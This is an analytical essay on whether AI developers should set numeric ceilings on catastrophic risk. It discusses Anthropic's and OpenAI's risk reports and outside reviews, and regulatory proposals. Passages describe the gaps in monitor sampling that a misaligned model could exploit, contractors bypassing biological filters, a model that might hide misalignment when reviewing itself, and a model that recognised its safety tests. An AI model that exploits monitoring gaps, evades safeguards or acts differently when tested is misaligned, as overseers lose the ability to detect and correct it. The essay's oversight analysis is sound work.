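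The report gives figures for one of the factors, the share of harm that nobody prevents. It argues in part that a misaligned model would need several attempts to do serious damage, and that Anthropic's monitors would catch at least one. One monitor reads a quarter of the prompts and outputs in which the most common coding tools might take an action with serious effects. If a model made ten harmful attempts there, the monitor would read at least one of them 94% of the time. Anthropic samples only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of ten attempts is about 2%, and a model would have to make nearly 350 attempts for the chance to reach 50%.

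These calculations assume that the attempts fall at random, but a model that knew the gaps could exploit them. Even an attempt that is read may go unreported. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real alarms. Staff then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Anthropic could have combined figures like these into a range for this one factor, with the assumptions stated, but it rates the factor in words instead.

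Anthropic attributed the August change from "very low" to "low" to the recent cybersecurity incidents and said that it reflected uncertainty more than new evidence about catastrophic harm. The change did not come from the decomposition. The Next Web reported that senior staff disagreed about whether to make it. The policy does not tie specific ratings to specific actions, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

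### Eleven months without filters

The same report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

About 50,000 people had access to the models, most of them able to hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got one of these jobs before April.

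After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If Claude Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations, this is good evidence that nobody was openly building a weapon. It is little help in estimating how likely the gap was to lead to harm, which depends on who might have taken the job.

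In fault-tree terms, this was a missing branch. Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed its rating for that period from very low to low. It also now considers it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This update is sensible and applies to every rating in the report, because an analyst who finds one missing branch should expect others.

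In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get direct access to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the gap the same day.

### Outside reviewers

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. But the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. These employees use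 the model every day and may well be right about its weaknesses, but they were judging their own employer's product. Their answers also concern the model's ability, which is only the first step towards estimating the risk of catastrophe.

By August Anthropic had a new test, made from problems its researchers had solved. Mythos 5 correctly diagnosed 50.3% of them and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That score is closer to a limit that an outsider could check, but the problems are internal, so only Anthropic can run the test.

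METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions at its request. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

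Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can also ask for one, but had not done so for the August report. Mythos 5 had the widest access of any reviewer, spending 24 minutes with internal messages, documents and code. It was also one of the two models assessed in the section it reviewed. It judged the section largely faithful, though in one place "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Such a review is a useful check on omissions but weak evidence about hidden misalignment, because a model that was hiding something would be unlikely to report it.

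### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's legal definition starts at just over 50 people, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A probability of catastrophe would therefore mean something different under each company's rules and under the law.

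OpenAI sets its limits on capabilities, which it rates "High" or "Critical" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI made that decision without estimating how often a catastrophe would follow.

In a governance framework issued in May 2026, OpenAI goes further and says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. But a ceiling also requires a figure that the estimated probability must not exceed, and OpenAI has not published one.

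In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. No regulator judges OpenAI's safety cases, unlike those of British nuclear operators. Their main advantage over a one-word rating is that readers can challenge a particular step in the argument, but this works only if OpenAI lets outsiders read the whole argument.

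### What an outsider could find breached

Most current rules can be broken in ways an outsider could prove. These breaches mostly concern procedure or what a model can do.

| Rule or policy | What an outsider could show |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A developer has no measurable tiers, or ignored its own |
| California's SB 53 | A developer published no framework, or reported an incident late |
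| Anthropic's policy | More than six months passed without a Risk Report |
| OpenAI's thresholds | A model has an ability that OpenAI said it lacked |
| A ceiling of one in a million per year | The developer's own estimate is above the limit, or depends on an implausible input |

The last row is hypothetical, and an outsider still couldn't show that the true rate was below the ceiling. But the developer would have made a claim that a catastrophe could contradict. If the ceiling had been met, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years would have been at most 1 in 100,000, so a catastrophe in that time would be overwhelming evidence against the claim. A catastrophe would also embarrass a company that had called its risk "low", but the company could say that it had been unlucky, since "low" doesn't mean never.

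A ceiling could also expose a problem before anyone was hurt. Suppose Anthropic had claimed in February that its models had less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a biological catastrophe. It later emerged that 50,000 contractors had been using the models without filters for most of a year. For the claim to hold, the average contractor's chance of causing a catastrophe would have had to be below 1 in 50 billion, even if nobody else posed any risk. Critics could then have asked Anthropic to defend that figure, given how little the vendors knew about the people they hired. Anthropic's actual rating was verbal, so critics could ask only whether "very low" should have been "low", which is the change Anthropic made.

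## Should a ceiling be set before it can be checked?

A developer that accepted a ceiling would be making a claim that only a catastrophe could clearly contradict. Some people would set a ceiling anyway and stop any developer that can't show its system complies. Others would treat the numbers as advice, wait for better estimates, or write safety rules without probabilities.

### One system, judged in different ways

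Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of one catastrophe per million years for each AI system. A developer builds a fault tree for a new system from experts' estimates and gets a best estimate of one per ten million years. But similar systems have run for only 300 years in total without a catastrophe, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound of only one per 100 years.

| How the regulator judges the system | Figure for the system | Verdict |
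|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 10 million | Pass, with a factor of 10 to spare |
| Upper bound | 1 in 100 | Fail, by a factor of 10,000 |
| Improvement on a last model estimated at 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | Pass |
| Improvement on a last model estimated at 1 in 20 million | 1 in 10 million | Fail |

Judging developers by improvement ignores the ceiling. A developer could pass by lowering its risk from 1 in 50 to 1 in 60, or fail even though both its models were far below the ceiling. The result also depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose their baselines for marginal risk inconsistently.

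The best estimate is correct only if the fault tree is correct. If the developer accepts a 5% chance that the true annual rate is 1 in 100 or worse, the system's chance of causing a catastrophe next year is at least 5% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the ceiling of 1 in 1,000,000. Ord and colleagues used the same arithmetic to account for the chance that a risk argument is flawed.

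A defender of the system could reply that the upper bound is high only because the record is short. A new toaster model with 300 toaster-years of use would have the same upper bound on its chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody would ban it. The statistical point is fair, but people have a specific reason to fear advanced AI that doesn't apply to toasters.

### Set it now and make developers prove it

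Stuart Russell would in effect judge the system by its upper bound. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes his September 2026 article in The Guardian, a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had compared his plan for pacing AI development to the safety car that slows a Formula 1 race without stopping it. Russell replied that an aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He added that Boeing doesn't release a new aircraft every year and hope there will be time to finish the tests. Russell found some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models above a certain level of capability should need certificates.

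*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises the companies on similar grounds. The three work at MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, but wrote the paper as individuals. They reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to 2025, some of which have since been replaced, and found that none specified how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk. They want every developer to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the chance that its tests miss something, and to show how it got each number. They think a developer should stop if the risk is greater than the expected benefits justify. The acceptable risk rises with the benefits, so this isn't quite a ceiling.

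Collman and colleagues illustrate the burden of proof with Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left out the danger of highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. They would not fault the developer in the example for having a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, because they think an honest assessment should be very uncertain where people understand little.

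At present, inconclusive evidence tends to favour the developer. In the podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. They told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Russell's rule, the same finding would have stopped the release.

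The main objection is that the rule amounts to a ban. A developer would need 3 million system-years without a catastrophe to get the upper bound on its risk below one in a million, so every advanced system would fail. The rule would also treat careful and careless developers alike, giving neither a reason to improve unless improvement could eventually lead to a pass.

Some people on this side accept that the evidence calls for a ban. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, says that developers need clear evidence of safety before they build AI that rapidly improves itself, and that they are nowhere close to having it. He admits that nobody knows whether such systems would take control, and he sees this uncertainty as a reason to stop. Russell thinks that humanity has a right to halt the technology despite the trillions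 of dollars already invested. Mint reported that he also told an audience in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe". If he is right, today's models would fail the test because of how they are built, and the rule would push developers towards designs they can prove are safe.

Ralston wants a narrower ban than the objection suggests. He would keep today's models and go on building specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. A ceiling alone would rule out today's general-purpose models, because they also lack the evidence to meet it. The regulator would need a capability threshold to decide which systems must prove their safety, so even the strictest position depends partly on the kind of threshold companies already use.

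Whether a ban does more harm than good depends on the risk it is meant to prevent. If the true rate of catastrophic failure is 1 in 10 million, a ban would delay the system's benefits for almost no gain in safety, but if it is 1 in 100, releasing the system would be reckless. A regulator can't tell from the developer's evidence which is true, so when it assigns the burden of proof, it chooses whether to risk banning a safe system or releasing a dangerous one.

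### Let the numbers inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues would not approve or reject a system on risk estimates alone. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to commission more thorough tests from outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. Until estimates improve, they would use risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

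For example, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 per year to the chance of a major biological attack. Experts estimate the added risk for models with different scores on a test of laboratory skills:

| Test score | Added risk per year |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 80% | 1 in 300 |

The developer could then require stronger safeguards once a model scores 60%. If the experts' estimates were five times too low, however, a model scoring 40% would already be at the limit, so a cautious developer would set its threshold at 40%. The numbers can help the developer choose a threshold even if they aren't exactly right.

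Using one unit for different dangers also makes inconsistencies visible. If a company's own estimates implied that its cybersecurity threshold allowed a hundred times as many expected deaths as its biological one, it would have a reason to reconsider both. Such a gap is hard to notice when one threshold concerns software flaws and the other concerns laboratory skills.

A company can ignore a limit that only informs decisions. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, if it has good reasons to think the estimates are unreliable. All such estimates are currently unreliable, so any company could use that exception. Requiring companies to notify a regulator who can refuse would solve much of this problem. The approach also needs a test of when estimates are reliable enough to determine decisions, or they could stay advisory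 forever.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a paper on estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, argues more optimistically that putting numbers on the parts of a threshold makes it easier to defend and test. This is convincing for measurable parts, such as how often an attack succeeds, but it doesn't help much with the step from a successful attack to a catastrophe.

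### Wait until the numbers mean more

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Karnofsky (2024) prefers rough commitments that companies release early and revise often. He compares them to a "minimum viable product", a basic first version of software released to learn from users. He would spend less effort criticising the commitments for lacking rigour and more effort checking how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

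Karnofsky expects that mature risk management could take decades, and he doesn't want to leave AI unrestricted until then. He considers it unrealistic either to halt AI development for that long or to let it continue without rules. But he thought precise answers about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons might be impossible to get until systems that clearly posed the danger existed. In 2024, researchers had no such systems to study, and no cases or statistics.

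That part of his argument has since weakened. Anthropic now thinks its models may give some attackers significant help, and several companies have had agents break into outside systems. Researchers can study those models and incidents, even though they can't derive a rate of catastrophes from them.

Frequent revision also doesn't guarantee improvement. A company can loosen a commitment as easily as tighten it, as Anthropic arguably did when it replaced its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026. Software companies can learn from a bad first version because they survive it, but the first catastrophic AI failure may not be survivable.

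*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more fundamental difficulty. The standard way of assigning probabilities requires describing the set of possible events, and nobody can describe all the ways frontier AI might go wrong. Economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this "radical uncertainty". The paper acknowledges that some probability theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, did not accept the standard requirements.

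This is a serious problem for a fault tree, but less of one for the ceiling itself. An event such as "AI systems cause a million extra deaths this year" either happens or doesn't, and a regulator can define it without listing the causes. But the regulator lacks a good reason to choose one probability for it over another.

Diego Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (2025) collects risk limits from many fields, such as the target for American bridges of about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life. He thinks people are far too comfortable with much higher chances of human extinction. But he worries that if regulators demanded a number, AI companies would respond with "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", or with clever arguments that the chance of doom is one in ten billion. He would rather companies reduce the risk as far as is reasonably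 practicable and be very cautious.

Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that is generally optimistic about technology, distrusts these numbers for nearly the opposite reason. Its writers think that talk of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, distracts people from likelier disasters. They want analysts to examine the pathways and assumptions behind any seemingly precise figure. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. That is a good argument for defining catastrophe more broadly, but it doesn't show that a limit on catastrophes would be useless.

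One developer has said that current tests can't provide fixed numerical indicators of dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the developer's framework 0% for numerical thresholds and argued that it should at least publish the tests and limits it uses now. Those limits could be deliberately cautious until better indicators exist. This is a good answer for test scores, which the developer already has, but a limit on catastrophes needs a probability that nobody has.

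### Rules without probabilities

Engineers in older industries also use rules that contain no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers check that a reactor would survive a fixed list of severe accidents. For instance, the emergency cooling must protect the core when a large coolant pipe breaks, even if the worst single failure in the safety systems happens at the same time. Similarly, an airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that is.

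The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is meant to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. The Navy certifies a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull measurements and records of where its materials came from. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers still use probabilities to help improve the design of new technologies without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

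The Navy started SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and it hasn't lost a certified submarine since. That record is impressive, but it can't establish a very low loss rate. Even 5,000 submarine-years without a loss would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,700 per submarine per year.

For AI, a regulator could forbid some uses and require several layers of protection for others. Jackson and colleagues mention the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. The US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) has called for a federal agency to certify, before a model is released, that its developer can contain it, with kill switches and human permission for any rewriting. Releasing an uncertified model would be a crime. In the example above, an inspector could find out within weeks whether the system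 has a working off switch and whether one fault could disable both of its monitors, and the gap between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 would not affect the result.

Such rules protect only against dangers their writers anticipated, and a model may find ways around a rule that seems to have no gaps. The rules also do not establish how much protection is enough. A developer with two monitors and another with three could both comply, and nobody would know whether either system was acceptably safe.

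ALARP doesn't settle that either. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and no known safeguard would lower it. The developer has then done everything reasonably practicable, and ALARP alone would let it continue. The British upper limit on risk prevents this, but applying it again requires an estimate of the risk.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They would demand firm guarantees against these harms and use probability estimates for the remaining risks. Engineers can't prove that a probability is zero, but they can show that a system withstands specified failures under stated conditions, for example, that an airliner can keep flying after losing an engine.

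Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers of current AI can't provide even this kind of proof for loss of control. If a regulator required such proofs today, the result would be much the same as under Russell's rule. The combination avoids a ban only if regulators accept weaker evidence for now or limit the proofs to things engineers can already check, such as whether a computer has a network connection.

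### Would an uncheckable number discipline developers or mislead everyone else?

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company has strong incentives to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, but it gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. Collman and colleagues expect the same pressure, because an honest figure could frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should be doing this work.

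A developer can lower its estimate without lying. Suppose a third of honest estimates of a risk are too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. If the developer commissions five estimates and publishes the lowest, that figure will typically be more than ten times too low. A system just over the ceiling could then be reported with a best estimate of one in ten million.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators make their own estimates or require outside assessors, and that a different assessor handle each step of a scenario. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much AI helps with getting the idea, another with acquiring the pathogen, and others with growing, preparing and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total towards the limit, but nobody sees how the steps depend on one another, and the developer may still get to choose the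 steps. A regulator could also make developers register their method in advance and publish every estimate they commission.

Khanna's proposal for compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to estimate risks accurately, since they lose money when they underestimate them. That could work for a billion-dollar cyberattack, but not for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer's losses would not increase with any damage beyond that point.

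Past cases offer some support to both sides. The optimistic figure from NASA's managers went largely unchallenged in public until Challenger broke up, but outside scientists rejected the reasoning behind the Kansas laboratory's figure before the laboratory opened. They could do this because they had the calculation, the expertise to follow it, and a mandate from Congress to review it. Collman and colleagues want the same for AI. They expect people to dispute any figure a company publishes, and say this is part of the reason to publish it. Where secrecy matters, they would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators, provided the regulators could halt the work.

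Without such reviewers, a number that can't be checked is more likely to mislead. "One in ten million" sounds like an aviation safety figure, and people would probably repeat it without the upper bound of 1 in 100. A regulator could require developers to always state both figures.

### Who may decide

Evidence can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a limit for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

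Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set and monitor the thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty. They don't count the AI industry's joint safety bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to slow down, but that investors would replace any who did so alone.

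Critics of regulation also worry that it would give the leading companies too much power. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should write the safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, sees the leading firms' calls for regulation as requests for protection from competition. The concern is reasonable if a ceiling comes with paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. A ceiling that no new system could meet would block the leaders' next models too, but would preserve their current lead.

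A ceiling set by one country would leave some of these problems unsolved. InternetUA reports that President Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe "fake" and argued that legal limits would help China. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit for AI may need to count harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally. Most of the people exposed to that harm would have no vote on the limit, whether an American regulator or an American company set it.
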